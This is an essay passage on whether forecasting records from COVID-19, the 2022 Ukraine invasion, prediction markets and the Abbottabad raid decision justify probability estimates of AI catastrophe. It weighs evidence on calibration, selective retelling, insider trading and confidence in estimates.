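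At the start of each week, the experts predicted the number of confirmed US cases by the end of that week. In the first four surveys, their combined median was on average 51% too low. The typical expert did worse than the unskilled forecaster in each of the first five surveys, then better in seven of the remaining eight. From 9 March the experts received weekly feedback on their earlier predictions, and over the last nine surveys the average error of the combined median was 2.5%.

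The experts did better on a longer-range question, how many Americans would die of COVID-19 by the end of 2020. Across five surveys from mid-March to early May, their central estimates ran from 150,000 to a little over 250,000. The COVID Tracking Project, which compiled official figures, counted 336,802 deaths. All five ranges included that number, but they were very wide. The 16 March range began at 6,000, and the 30 March range extended to 1.7 million.

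These forecasts contained useful information, even though wide ranges are hard to get wrong. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the experts together gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. A model that the federal government used later that month predicted 81,000. This is the best evidence from the pandemic that people can give informative odds early in a new disaster. However, the experts had a theory of how infections multiply and early data from other countries on how many patients died. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone has a comparable theory for AI extinction.

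Other experts were much too confident in their forecasts. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) surveyed 140 British experts, mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, and 2,086 members of the public. Nearly all of them responded between 7 and 12 April 2020. Participants made four predictions for the end of the year, each with a best estimate and a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. If they had been well calibrated, about three-quarters of the ranges would have contained the answer.

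| Prediction | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts' ranges that held the outcome | Public's ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

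The last three outcomes are estimates, and the test had only four questions, all related. Participants also gave their best guess before their range, which tends to make ranges too narrow. But these weaknesses could hardly explain results this far below 75%. Knowledge of the subject clearly helped, since even highly numerate members of the public did much worse than the experts, but the experts were still not good judges of how much they knew.

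Recchia and colleagues also mention that in early May 2020, McAndrew and Reich put their question about US deaths to both experts and Metaculus users. The experts' median was 256,000 and the Metaculus median was 197,000. Both were too low, but the experts' was closer. On other COVID-19 questions, practised forecasters on Metaculus appear to have beaten the experts, so it is unclear which group forecast the pandemic better.

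### Forecasters against models

Later in the pandemic, researchers could test forecasters against a harder benchmark than a naive rule. Teams around the world were publishing forecasts from computer models, and several projects averaged these into an ensemble that was usually more accurate than the individual models.

*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) compares a model ensemble with human forecasts collected every week from October 2020 to March 2021, looking one to four weeks ahead. The error measure penalizes both wide ranges and outcomes that fall outside them. For forecasts two weeks ahead, the crowd's error was 0.89 times the model ensemble's on cases and 1.26 times on deaths. The researchers suggest that people notice things that models leave out, such as a new lockdown, but have trouble estimating how many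 deaths will follow from a known number of cases.

Only 32 people contributed to the crowd forecast, most dropped out after one round, and the two who forecast every week co-wrote the study. The forecasters were overconfident, especially about cases. Their 90% ranges for cases contained the outcome 55% of the time two weeks ahead and only 38% four weeks ahead. Their ranges for deaths were mostly only slightly too narrow. Both the people and the models usually failed to predict turning points. When cases in Germany peaked in November 2020, every method missed the peak, although the human forecasters adapted fastest once it had passed. One model extrapolated the recent rate of spread and overshot badly, which is a good reason not to treat exponential growth as a reliable rule for every stage of an epidemic.

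The results were closer in a British follow-up, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024). The crowd and the European model ensemble performed about equally well on cases and deaths in the summer of 2021, though the comparison depended on the details of the scoring. The ensemble included the crowd's forecasts, so the two were not fully independent.

*Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022) tested the forecasting sites directly. Between January and June 2021, 333 people from Good Judgment Open and 71 from Metaculus answered 33 questions about the United States, one to three weeks ahead. Their combined forecast was closer to the truth than the model ensemble on three of six questions about cases and four of six about deaths. For cases, the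 average error was 33.5% for people and 32.8% for models. For deaths, it was 7% for people and 10% for models. People did worst on the spread of new variants, where they had the least data. Their average error on those questions was 57%, and it reached 153% in the last survey.

This fits an older result that Bosse and colleagues cite. People beat computer models at forecasting two American flu seasons, but did slightly worse than models when chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, reached parts of the Americas where it had been almost unknown. In these studies, human judgment did best where forecasters had seen something similar before, which weakens the case for citing epidemics as proof of skill on new events.

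The most recent comparison is *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (Munday, Rosello and colleagues, 2025). The researchers interviewed 15 specialists during the last months of the 2018–2020 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For each local health zone, a specialist distributed 20 chips, each representing a 5% probability, over possible numbers of cases in the coming month. The researchers converted these distributions into probabilities of reaching 2, 6, 10 and 20 cases and compared the specialists' Brier scores with those of two mathematical models.

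The experts' combined forecast did about as well as the models. Twelve of the 15 experts systematically gave too high a probability to small clusters and too low a probability to large ones. In January 2020 they gave no chance to 20 or more cases in the town of Beni, which then had 22. Under the logarithmic score, that error would have outweighed everything else they got right. The experts had correctly identified Beni as high risk and still ruled out the worst outcome, which is the kind of error that matters most for catastrophes.

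### Tracking an outbreak and foreseeing one

Nearly all of this evidence concerns an outbreak that had already begun. Forecasters had a recent count to start from and received new figures weekly or even daily, and most questions closed within a month. People who did badly could find out quickly and adjust, as McAndrew and Reich's experts did. None of these studies tested the different task of foreseeing in 2019 that a new virus would soon cause a pandemic.

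Tetlock drew a similar distinction when Law interviewed him in June 2020. He said experts had been very good at warning about "the fundamental danger", while talented amateurs seemed better at putting accurate probabilities on what would happen next. On this view, the skill that forecasting tournaments reward became useful after people who knew about viruses had given the warning.

Sell and colleagues ran a forecasting tournament that shows why foresight is hard to test. It began in January 2019, a year before the pandemic. Over 15 months, 562 volunteers, most of them health professionals, answered 61 questions about 19 diseases. Their combined forecast had a Brier score 48% lower than chance and beat every individual. But the organizers asked about COVID-19 only after it had emerged. They needed questions that an official source could settle by a fixed date, and found that poor reporting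 ruled out many questions about emerging outbreaks, where forecasts would have been most valuable. They also said that some of their answer ranges should have gone higher.

In the Ebola study, experts could name zones outside the common list where they expected the disease to appear. In December 2019, two unlisted zones, Butembo and Katwa, reached the threshold of two cases. Only two of the ten experts had named them, while seven had named Oicha, which stayed below it. Over the next three months experts named more zones, and none reached the threshold. The experts still did better than the models at this task, so their local knowledge was useful, but they were predicting where a known disease would spread next and had a map of the current outbreak.

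In 2019, someone estimating the risk of a pandemic could at least have started with history. Influenza pandemics had occurred in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, or about four in a century, which suggests a chance of roughly one in three over any ten years. That calculation takes no special skill, and it doesn't predict when the next pandemic will start or how bad it will be. Warnings alone don't show skill either, since people who warn about every new virus will eventually be right. Some prominent experts had said that H5N1 bird flu could kill up to 200 million people, but it had killed 455 by early 2020.

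Estimating the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 is much more like foreseeing a pandemic than tracking one. Forecasters have no series of similar events to extrapolate from and will get no weekly feedback on the final outcome. They are also worse off than a pandemic forecaster in 2019, who had earlier pandemics to count and a theory of how diseases spread. The task would be more like tracking if AI did harm through a growing series of accidents or attacks, because forecasters could then follow the numbers and correct their mistakes, but they could not do so if the first serious failure were itself the catastrophe. The pandemic results are therefore a good argument for recording AI incidents and asking forecasters to predict next month's, but they give little support to any estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100.

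## Forecasts of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine and other political shocks

Defenders of AI catastrophe estimates also cite Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began on 24 February 2022. It is a better test than the pandemic in one respect, because forecasters put odds on the invasion before it began, while Russia was denying any plan to attack and many prominent commentators were arguing that it would not happen.

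### The Metaculus forecast

Metaculus' *Will Russia invade Ukrainian territory before 2023?* (2021) opened on 11 December and attracted 1,157 forecasters. On 15 December, when about 100 people had answered, the community's median forecast was 34%. It was 45% on 28 January and jumped overnight to 70% on 11 February. The table combines these three figures with five from Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) and scores each against a constant forecast of 50%.

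| Date | Forecast | Squared gap | Log | Better than 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December | 35% | 0.42 | −1.05 | No |
| 15 December | 34% | 0.44 | −1.08 | No |
| 18 January | 52% | 0.23 | −0.65 | Barely |
| 28 January | 45% | 0.30 | −0.80 | No |
| 11 February | 70% | 0.09 | −0.36 | Yes |
| 12 February | 65% | 0.12 | −0.43 | Yes |
| 19 February | 75% | 0.06 | −0.29 | Yes |
| 22 February | 89% | 0.01 | −0.12 | Yes |
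| Constant 50% | | 0.25 | −0.69 | |

Metaculus's forecast of an invasion fell in late January, four weeks before the invasion, although Metaculus describes the forecast's rise as steady. The probability was clearly above 50% only in the last two weeks.

Over the question's whole life, the community's baseline score was −6.1, slightly worse than the 0 that a constant forecast of 50% would have earned. The median score on the site's yes-or-no questions was +17 in late 2023. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that when a question resolves early, the time left until its scheduled close is scored as zero. This pulls the overall score towards zero but can't turn a positive score negative. The community still beat the average participant on this question, and the same FAQ warns that scores on individual questions are "not very informative", which applies to good scores as well as bad ones.

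A coin flip is also an odd benchmark for a rare event. States seldom invade their neighbours, and someone who gave the invasion a 2% chance for that reason would have had a squared gap of 0.96. The community's 35% in December was a large move from 2% in the right direction. But tens of thousands of Russian troops were near the border by then, so it was no longer sensible to rely only on the general frequency of invasions.

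### Why defenders count it as a success

Defenders contrast these forecasts with the confident opinions that experts published. In mid-December, *Foreign Policy* ran an article with a headline saying that Moscow probably wouldn't move on Ukraine. On 9 February, Al Jazeera published one called "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Readers who saw only those headlines would have had little reason to prepare, whereas a 34% or 45% chance of invasion would have given them good reason to, even though both forecasts scored worse than a forecast of 50% would have.

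*Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, a review of the English-language expert literature, found that most of these analysts had expected the Russian government to avoid an invasion because it would bring sanctions, isolation and a long war. They were right about those consequences but underestimated how much risk the government would accept and how badly it would misjudge the war.

Skilled forecasters made this mistake too. The superforecaster Robert de Neufville told 80,000 Hours (2022) that his view in January had been "I don't think it makes sense. So probably not." He thought many good forecasters had done the same, and compared this reasoning to what intelligence analysts call mirror imaging, the assumption that other people see a situation as you do.

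The contrast also depends on which experts one counts. Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues surveyed international relations scholars at US universities between 16 December and 31 January for *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report* (2022). Of the 378 who answered a question about Ukraine, 56% said that Russia would use military force there within a year, 20% said it would not and 24% didn't know. Among the general public, 62% of the 1,000 US adults polled on 24–26 January for *Daily Survey* (2022) thought an invasion within two years was very or fairly likely.

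These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities, so nobody can score them against Metaculus. If every scholar had put the chance at 55%, all of them might have answered yes. The scholars' question was also broader. *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, points out that a yes could have meant a minor operation, which many people expected at the time. Even so, the surveys make it hard to claim that forecasters saw the danger while experts in general did not.

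Some defenders also judge forecasters and pundits by different standards. *Predicting a global catastrophe*, which treats the invasion as a model for how people would foresee a worldwide disaster, credits Metaculus with a successful prediction and lists Scott Alexander and the journalist Matthew Yglesias among the pundits who failed. But Yglesias had put the chance of an invasion at 40% in January, and Alexander had put it between 40% and 50% on January 31, when Metaculus was at 44%.

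### Superforecasters and prediction markets

Other forecasts of the invasion varied widely. In mid-February, Alexander's *Mantic Monday* cited forecaster Clay Graubard's comparison of the main platforms, where the probabilities ranged from about 48% to 60%. Manifold, a play-money market, was at 36%, and Insight Prediction, a new real-money market, was at 22%. The questions had different end dates and definitions of an invasion, which explains some of the spread but hardly explains the 22%.

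After the invasion, Alexander wrote in *Ukraine Warcasting* that Metaculus looked better than Good Judgment's superforecasters, though he couldn't tell how much of the difference came from how the questions were worded. The superforecasters reacted most to the news, while the crowd forecast on INFER, a site largely funded by the US government, rose slowly. INFER's question, now archived as RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021), required at least 50,000 Russian troops to enter the country, and the last forecast was 89%.

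Metaculus also calculates a forecast that gives more weight to people with better track records, but in the final week before the invasion it was less accurate than the ordinary median. *900 Forecasters on Whether Russia Will Invade Ukraine* reports that the weighted forecast stood at 65% on about 18 February, when the median was 79%. This is only one case, and the weighting probably helps on most questions, but it weakens arguments that cite Ukraine as evidence for the value of track records.

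Some individuals did much better than any crowd. Graubard told 80,000 Hours that he had put the chance of an invasion at 62% on 1 January, lowered it while Russia and the United States were negotiating, and raised it to 88% by the start of February and 99% a few days before the invasion. Near the end he was spending eight or nine hours a day on the question. He credited his success to having a theory of what each side wanted, which helped him judge which news to take seriously. De Neufville accepted that Graubard's forecast had been much more accurate than his own, but thought 99% left too little room for things nobody had considered, a disagreement that a single outcome can't settle.

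### How much came from government warnings?

The US and British governments had information that forecasters lacked. In November 2021, a month before the Metaculus question opened, President Biden sent CIA director William Burns to warn Vladimir Putin about the consequences of an invasion (Taipei Times, 2026). US intelligence about a Russian plan involving 175,000 troops became public in early December, and INFER cited it when opening its question. On 22 January, Britain said that Moscow was planning to install a pro-Russian leader in Kyiv. Biden called an invasion "a distinct possibility" in late January, a phrase as vague as Kent's "serious possibility", and on 18 February said he was convinced that Putin had decided to attack. These warnings were well ahead of the crowd's forecasts, but they can't be scored because neither government published a percentage.

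The biggest jump in the forecasts followed one of these warnings. On Friday 11 February, Washington said that an attack could come at any time, and both governments told their citizens to leave Ukraine. Metaculus's forecast, which had been 49% on 2 February, reached 70% on the day of the warning. *Mantic Monday* describes a similar jump on the other platforms. Alexander had ignored the warning because he couldn't work out what evidence it was based on.

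The rise from 49% to 70% moved the odds of an invasion from 0.96:1 to 2.33:1. The crowd therefore treated everything it learned in those nine days as about 2.4 times as likely if Russia was going to invade as if it was not, which was quite a cautious response to news that included two governments evacuating their citizens.

The forecast rose 54 points between 12 December and 22 February, including 21 in those nine days. The 21 points don't measure the total effect of the warnings, because some may have come from other news, and official statements also influenced the forecast before and after. Even the 35% in December came after the leak about Russia's plans. By mid-February forecasters had other evidence, including satellite images of a new bridge in Belarus and Russia's withdrawal of its own embassy staff, but much of what they knew about Russian troops came from US officials.

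Believing those officials took some judgment, because their predecessors had been wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003 and Ukraine's own president was still reassuring the public. The forecasters showed more skill in deciding which source to trust than the commentators who dismissed the warnings, but foreseeing a war without such warnings is a different skill. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no equivalent of an intelligence agency that has seen the attacker's plans.

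### Kyiv, Kabul and Brexit

Many of the people who foresaw the invasion were badly wrong about what came next. *The Russia-Ukraine War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes an attack that analysts foresaw and a course of fighting that they misjudged with remarkable certainty. Crowds made the same mistake. In mid-February, forecasters thought that if Russia invaded, it had about a 30% chance of taking Kyiv. Russia never took the city, but on the first day of the war Metaculus put the chance that Kyiv would fall by 1 April as high as 90%. The forecast was still 69% a few days later, and *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) records a drop from 14% to 2% in the week before 21 March.

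The crowd's forecast about Kyiv seems to have been more accurate ten days before the war than on the day it began, though the two questions may have had different deadlines. New information doesn't always improve a forecast, particularly when all the forecasters are watching the same troop movements.

Success in predicting whether Russia would invade was also a poor guide to success in predicting how the war would go. *Ukraine Warcasting* graded several commentators on their predictions. The political writer Richard Hanania gave the invasion a 65% chance on 2 February, when Metaculus was at 49%, but wrongly expected little Ukrainian resistance. The military strategist Edward Luttwak argued correctly that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine, but wrongly concluded that it would therefore not try. Alexander tentatively concluded that expertise is real but very narrow. The two questions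 were about the same war in the same month, so this result counts against the hope that forecasting skill will carry over from wars to AI.

Kabul fell to the Taliban on 15 August 2021. Hanania recalls that Metaculus gave a 60% chance of this happening by 2026, and still did a week before the city fell. As a forecast of whether Kabul would fall by 2026, this was fair, with a squared error of 0.16. But if the risk was the same every month until 2026, 60% implies a chance of only about 1.7% in any one month. The forecast would have been little help to anyone deciding when to evacuate an embassy. In May, Hanania had given a 55% chance that the city would fall by the end of 2021, which was far more useful.

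The most familiar forecasting failure came with Britain's vote to leave the European Union on 23 June 2016. Betting odds put the chance of a Leave vote at 20–25%, both a month beforehand and on the eve of the vote. At 25%, the squared gap between forecast and outcome was 0.56. A gap that large doesn't by itself make the odds unreasonable. But a month of campaigning and polling had brought them hardly any closer to the result, even though a great deal of money was at stake and the question was very clear.

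### Surprises that nobody asked about

There was a forecasting question about Brexit, but there appears to be no public probability, from a month or a day beforehand, for an attack like the one Hamas made on southern Israel on 7 October 2023. Martin (2023), in *Surprise attacks on Israel suggest ‘shocking’ failure of intelligence agencies*, reported that day that it had taken the Israelis completely by surprise. Good Judgment Open's *Before 9 April 2024, will Israel publicly announce or acknowledge a hostage/prisoner* (2023) opened on 8 October, Metaculus' series *Israel-Gaza Conflict* (2023) began on 9 October, and RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Israel and Hamas agree to a ceasefire in the next month?* (2023) started taking forecasts on 12 October. All of these questions took the attack as their starting point.

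A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that widely held assumptions about Hamas led senior Israelis to dismiss signs of an attack, and suggests that crowd forecasting might have helped them avoid those errors. But it could have helped only if someone had asked forecasters about a major attack, and officials who were confident that Hamas neither could nor would mount one had little reason to commission that question.

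Missing questions make forecasters look better than they are, because a surprise that nobody asked about doesn't count against anyone's Brier score. Good Judgment's *Full Marks from The Economist* celebrated the company's superforecasters' results on nine questions for 2023. Eight had turned out as they expected and the ninth was still open. Four of those eight were about dramatic things that didn't happen, such as a clash over Taiwan or the removal of Putin. The list had no question about an attack on Israel. The superforecasters deserve credit for their results, but the results don't measure how well they would have foreseen the event that mattered most in the Middle East that year.

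Several platforms and surveys have asked about extinction from AI, so the missing questions are more likely to concern the steps that lead to a catastrophe. If the first serious failure of an advanced AI system takes a form nobody has imagined, there will be no earlier forecast of it to check, and forecasters' records on AI will look better than they should.

### Successes that people retell

The other distortion comes from which forecasts people choose to mention. Suppose a site gives a 70% chance to each of 20 possible crises and 14 of them happen, so its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Suppose an alarmist also gives a 70% chance to each of 20 crises, but only six happen. If people hear only about the crises that happened, both forecasters will seem to have been right every time.

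This makes Ukraine an attractive example. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* attributes the team's fourth place on Insight Prediction to one large bet on the invasion. A bet on a crisis that fizzled out would be less likely to appear on that page. Hendrix and colleagues asked the other half of their sample whether China would use force against Taiwan within a year. Of those who answered, 69% said no and 11% said yes. The majority was right about that too, but hardly anyone cites that forecast.

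Fixing the questions in advance and publishing every result prevents selective retelling of forecasts. *Who Predicted 2022* describes a contest in which 508 people gave probabilities for 71 events of that year, including the invasion, and the organizers scored all of them. The Good Judgment Project's tournaments had the same advantage. Such records can still leave out relevant events, because someone has to choose the questions.

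### Inside information in prediction markets

A further problem with markets is that one trader may already know the answer and move the price towards it. Suppose a contract on a coup trades at 5 cents on the dollar, and an officer in the plot buys until the price reaches 60 cents. When the coup happens, the squared gap between price and outcome will be 0.16 instead of 0.90. The price will look like a good forecast, although nobody who relied on public evidence thought the coup likely.

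Something like this seems to have happened in January 2026. US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. For most of the previous day, prices on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, implied a less than 10% chance that he would lose power by the end of the month. A recently opened account had bet about $30,000 on his removal, some of it only hours before the raid, and made more than $400,000. Market prices gave little warning of the raid, but a larger bet by the same trader could have made them look prescient.

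*A Manifold Market Leaked the AI Extinction Statement* describes a clearer case of inside information, in a play-money market. On 20 May 2023, a user called Quinesweeper, who knew that another statement on AI risk was on its way, created questions about whether a well-known one would appear by the end of May, June or July. The statement appeared on 30 May, signed by the heads of several leading AI companies. A high probability on such a question would have been evidence of a leak rather than of skill at predicting the politics of AI.

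Inside information probably doesn't explain the Ukraine forecasts. Metaculus uses a median, which one person among 900 can barely move, and the real-money market Insight Prediction was less accurate, at only 78% on the eve of the invasion. In a small market, a wealthy trader who is wrong can move the price as easily as one with inside information. Insight Prediction's founder, Douglas Campbell, explained that a single large trader had bought most of the "no" contracts, and that others, including Campbell, had not bet enough to correct the price.

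Nobody has inside knowledge of whether humanity will survive until 2100, so defenders of AI catastrophe estimates need evidence that people can reach accurate probabilities by reasoning from public information. Market prices that reflect inside information are weak evidence of this, though they are still useful for predicting events. Markets on the release dates of AI models are especially weak evidence, since employees of the companies may know the dates and be trading on that knowledge.

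## National security decisions made with explicit probabilities

The crowds that forecast the invasion of Ukraine did not have to decide anything. Defenders of AI catastrophe estimates also point to people who did, such as presidents who had to order a raid or hold back with only rough odds to go on. Their argument has four steps:

1. Governments regularly make grave decisions about events that can happen only once, using odds that rest on judgment.
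2. This is defensible, because acting and waiting both assume something about what is likely, and advisers who state their odds at least let others question them.
3. An AI catastrophe is also a one-off event with very high stakes.
4. Anyone who accepts explicit odds in national security but rejects them for AI therefore has to say what makes AI different.

In the chapter *Subjective Probability and International Politics*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman defends the second step. He argues that nearly all important judgments of likelihood in foreign policy are subjective, and that no analyst could accept the implications of calling them all meaningless. For example, a US president who took that view would have no reason to plan for an attack by Russia before an attack by Canada.

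### The compound in Abbottabad

In 2010, US intelligence officers followed a man they believed to be Osama bin Laden's former courier to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Much of what they learned about it fitted bin Laden, but it also fitted another senior terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) uses published accounts to report the probabilities that advisers gave President Barack Obama in spring 2011 that bin Laden was there. The head of the CIA team hunting bin Laden said 95%. Most people at a key meeting said about 80%, and the senior CIA analyst Michael Morell said 60%. The lowest figure, which accounts give as 30% or 40%, came from a "red team" told to argue against the evidence.

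Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty. The public radio station KUER (2014) broadcast a clip in which he called it "a 55-45 situation".

Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser think Obama's figure of 50% was too low. If estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% seem equally credible, the sensible summary is their average, 69%. The red team's estimate of 40% deserved less weight than the others because its members had orders to be sceptical, and leaving it out raises the average to 78%. Obama would have had to give that estimate about three-quarters of the total weight to get down to 50%.

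The case for averaging rests on a thought experiment. One urn holds 40 red marbles out of 100 and another holds 80. Someone who draws a marble without knowing which urn it comes from should put the chance of red at 60%, unless they think one urn is more likely than the other. Friedman and Zeckhauser conclude that an adviser who says "between 40% and 80%", with no reason to favour any part of that range, has in effect said 60%.

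They suspect that Obama's figure reflects two common habits. People tend to say 50% when a problem confuses them, and they shade their estimates towards caution. Caution is reasonable when weighing outcomes, but it distorts probabilities. It can lower them, as when an official who fears a failed raid underestimates the chance that bin Laden is at home, or raise them, as when an official fears missing a terrorist plot and overestimates the chance that one is real.

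Reducing a range to one number is harder for the small probabilities in dispute over AI. Someone who knows only that a risk lies between 0.01% and 10% gets an average of about 5% by treating every value as equally plausible, but about 1.4% by treating every order of magnitude as equally plausible. Averaging does not remove this problem, which the principle of indifference also has.

Obama found the numbers confusing, but they led him to ask why the team leader and Morell were so far apart. He might never have asked if both had said "probably". Morell explained that they had seen the same evidence, but that the counterterrorism officers had recently had a run of successes, while he had worked on the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons and distrusted circumstantial cases. Morell later recalled that this exchange did much to frame the president's choice.

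Obama ordered the raid, and US forces found bin Laden in the compound and killed him. That outcome gives the team leader's 95% an excellent Brier score of 0.0025 and the red team's 40% a poor one of 0.36, but a single case cannot show who had judged the evidence better. Friedman and Zeckhauser likewise say of the whole process that a good result does not prove the reasoning behind it was sound. The dispute over the right number also did not change the decision, since Obama was willing to act at 50% or 55% and presumably would have been at 69%.

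### Why equal probabilities can call for different actions

Obama's advisers gave a spread of numbers partly to convey how unsure they were. Friedman and Zeckhauser think analysts should report that separately. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, distinguish the probability that a statement is true from the confidence an analyst has in the basis for that probability. Confidence, they argue, covers three different things:

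- how reliable the available evidence is, or how far the estimate rests on facts about the case and not on what the analyst believed beforehand;
- the range of reasonable opinion, or how widely sensible people could differ after seeing that evidence;
- responsiveness to new information, or how far the estimate could move in the time available.

Responsiveness matters most for deciding when to act. In their earlier article, Friedman and Zeckhauser imagined three reports that Obama might have received in April 2011. All three put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 70%, but they differed in what analysts expected to believe a month later.

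- *Little to learn.* The estimate is equally likely to end up at 60%, 70% or 80%.
- *Some evidence on the way.* There is a 75% chance that the estimate rises to 80%, a 20% chance that it falls to 50%, and a 5% chance that analysts learn bin Laden is not there.
- *Possible proof.* There is a 35% chance that analysts confirm bin Laden is there, a 15% chance that they rule it out, and a 50% chance that the estimate stays at 70%.

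In each case, the possible future estimates average 70% when weighted by their probabilities. They must, because an analyst who expects the estimate to rise should raise it now.

Invented values show how the reports lead to different decisions. Suppose a raid gains 100 points if bin Laden is there and loses 150 if he is not, while not raiding scores 0. A raid is worthwhile if the probability that he is there is above 60%. At 70%, its expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25 points. Waiting is more valuable the more there is to learn, because the president can call off the raid if the news is bad.

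| Report | Raid now | Wait a month, then decide | Highest price worth paying for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little to learn | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Some evidence on the way | 25 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| Possible proof | 25 | 47.5 | 22.5 |

Waiting is risky because bin Laden might notice the surveillance and leave. If that risk amounts to a loss of 5 points, the president should order the raid immediately after the first report and wait after the other two. If it amounts to a loss of 15 points, only the chance of proof justifies waiting.

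Friedman and Zeckhauser think something like this explains the timing of the real raid. When Obama first heard about the compound in autumn 2010, he asked for more intelligence. By the following spring the agencies had run out of practical ways to get more, and each week of waiting increased the risk of discovery.

President George W. Bush faced a different situation in 2007, when intelligence officials found that Syria was building a nuclear reactor. CIA director Michael Hayden told Bush that it was surely part of a weapons programme, but that he could say so only with low confidence because nobody had found the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to strike. Friedman and Zeckhauser are not entirely consistent about this case, since they describe the evidence as unreliable in one place and as better than the evidence on Abbottabad in another. The difference in timing is clearer. The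 reactor was years from producing material for a bomb, so the United States could keep watching it at little cost. (Israel destroyed it later that year.)

Officials seem to grasp these distinctions without instruction. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security professionals fictional decisions, such as whether to raid a compound that might hold hostages, and randomly varied the probability and each kind of confidence. The prospect of new information had its largest effect on whether people wanted to wait. Even when analysts expected to learn little more, officials favoured delay more strongly if the analysts disagreed (5.01 on a seven-point scale, against 4.31 if they largely agreed). In another experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated all three kinds of confidence. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and the differences varied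 with the subject of the question, so they were not just random.

Most estimates of AI catastrophe are published without any indication of how much new evidence could change them. Two researchers might both say 3%, one because she expects safety tests over the next two years to move her to 0.5% or 15%, the other because he expects to learn nothing useful before companies build dangerous systems. A government that believed her would have good reason to pay for the tests and choose reversible measures, while one that believed him would have little reason to wait. Participants in the XPT disagreed widely and changed their estimates little after months of argument, but that does not show how they would respond to new evidence about AI systems.

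### The nuclear warning of autumn 2022

In September 2022, Ukrainian troops routed Russian forces near Kharkiv and turned towards Kherson in the south. US intelligence was intercepting Russian military conversations about nuclear use. In one, a very senior commander discussed the logistics of detonating a nuclear weapon on the battlefield (Sanger, 2024, *Biden’s Armageddon Moment*, *The New York Times*). The CIA warned that if Ukraine shattered the Russian lines and looked ready to retake Crimea, the chance of Russian nuclear use might rise to 50% or more. The journalist Bob Woodward reports in *Excerpts From 'War'* that the assessment had earlier been about 5% and then 10%.

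Accounts differ on the condition attached to the 50% estimate. ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine* reports from Woodward's book that it applied if Ukrainian forces surrounded 30,000 Russian troops in Kherson. Hennigan (2024) linked it to a breach of Crimea's defences. People easily forget the condition when they repeat the estimate as "a coin flip". Suppose officials thought it 20% likely that the condition would be met, and put the chance of nuclear use otherwise at 5%. The overall probability of nuclear use would then have been 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%.

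Some of the preparation began in May, when the estimate was still low. National security adviser Jake Sullivan set up a team to plan for unlikely but disastrous turns in the war, and it wrote a playbook of responses to a nuclear strike. After the 50% warning, Sullivan and the heads of the military worked through the moves and countermoves that might follow. They presented President Joe Biden with options that ranged from a harmless warning shot to conventional strikes inside Russia. Biden told advisers that he would not answer a nuclear strike in Ukraine with nuclear weapons, but he did not commit to any other response.

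Officials also tried to make the strike less likely. Sullivan, the secretary of state and the defence secretary called their Russian counterparts. The administration asked Germany's chancellor, who was about to visit Beijing, to urge Xi Jinping to speak out against nuclear use, and Xi did so. In November, CIA director William Burns warned the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service of "clear consequences". Hennigan adds that the United States rushed supplies to Europe.

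Waiting for better evidence would have been risky. A senior official quoted in ABC 17 News' *US prepared ‘rigorously’ for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine* was not certain the United States would have detected preparations for a small strike. Most of the steps officials took were small compared with the harm they might prevent, so they would have made sense at 10% as well as at 50%. The estimate may have added urgency, but the intercepts alone might have had the same effect.

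It is unclear whether 50% was a good estimate. Sanger wrote that nobody knew how to assess its accuracy, and *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says* (Bugos, 2022) described officials as divided over what the Russian conversations meant. The estimate was also never tested, because Russia pulled its troops back across the Dnipro river in November and Ukraine never surrounded them, according to *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* (The National Security Desk, 2026). A forecasting site would have cancelled a question whose condition was not met.

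Even a collapse without a nuclear strike would have been hard to interpret, because the warnings to Moscow might have caused Russia's restraint. In *The Fall Crisis of 2022*, Kühn (2025) concludes that without verifiable evidence, all the major theories of why states refrain from using nuclear weapons can partly explain this case. An estimate of AI risk could be hard to judge for the same reason. If a government acts on a high estimate and no catastrophe follows, some people will credit the policy and others will say the danger was never real.

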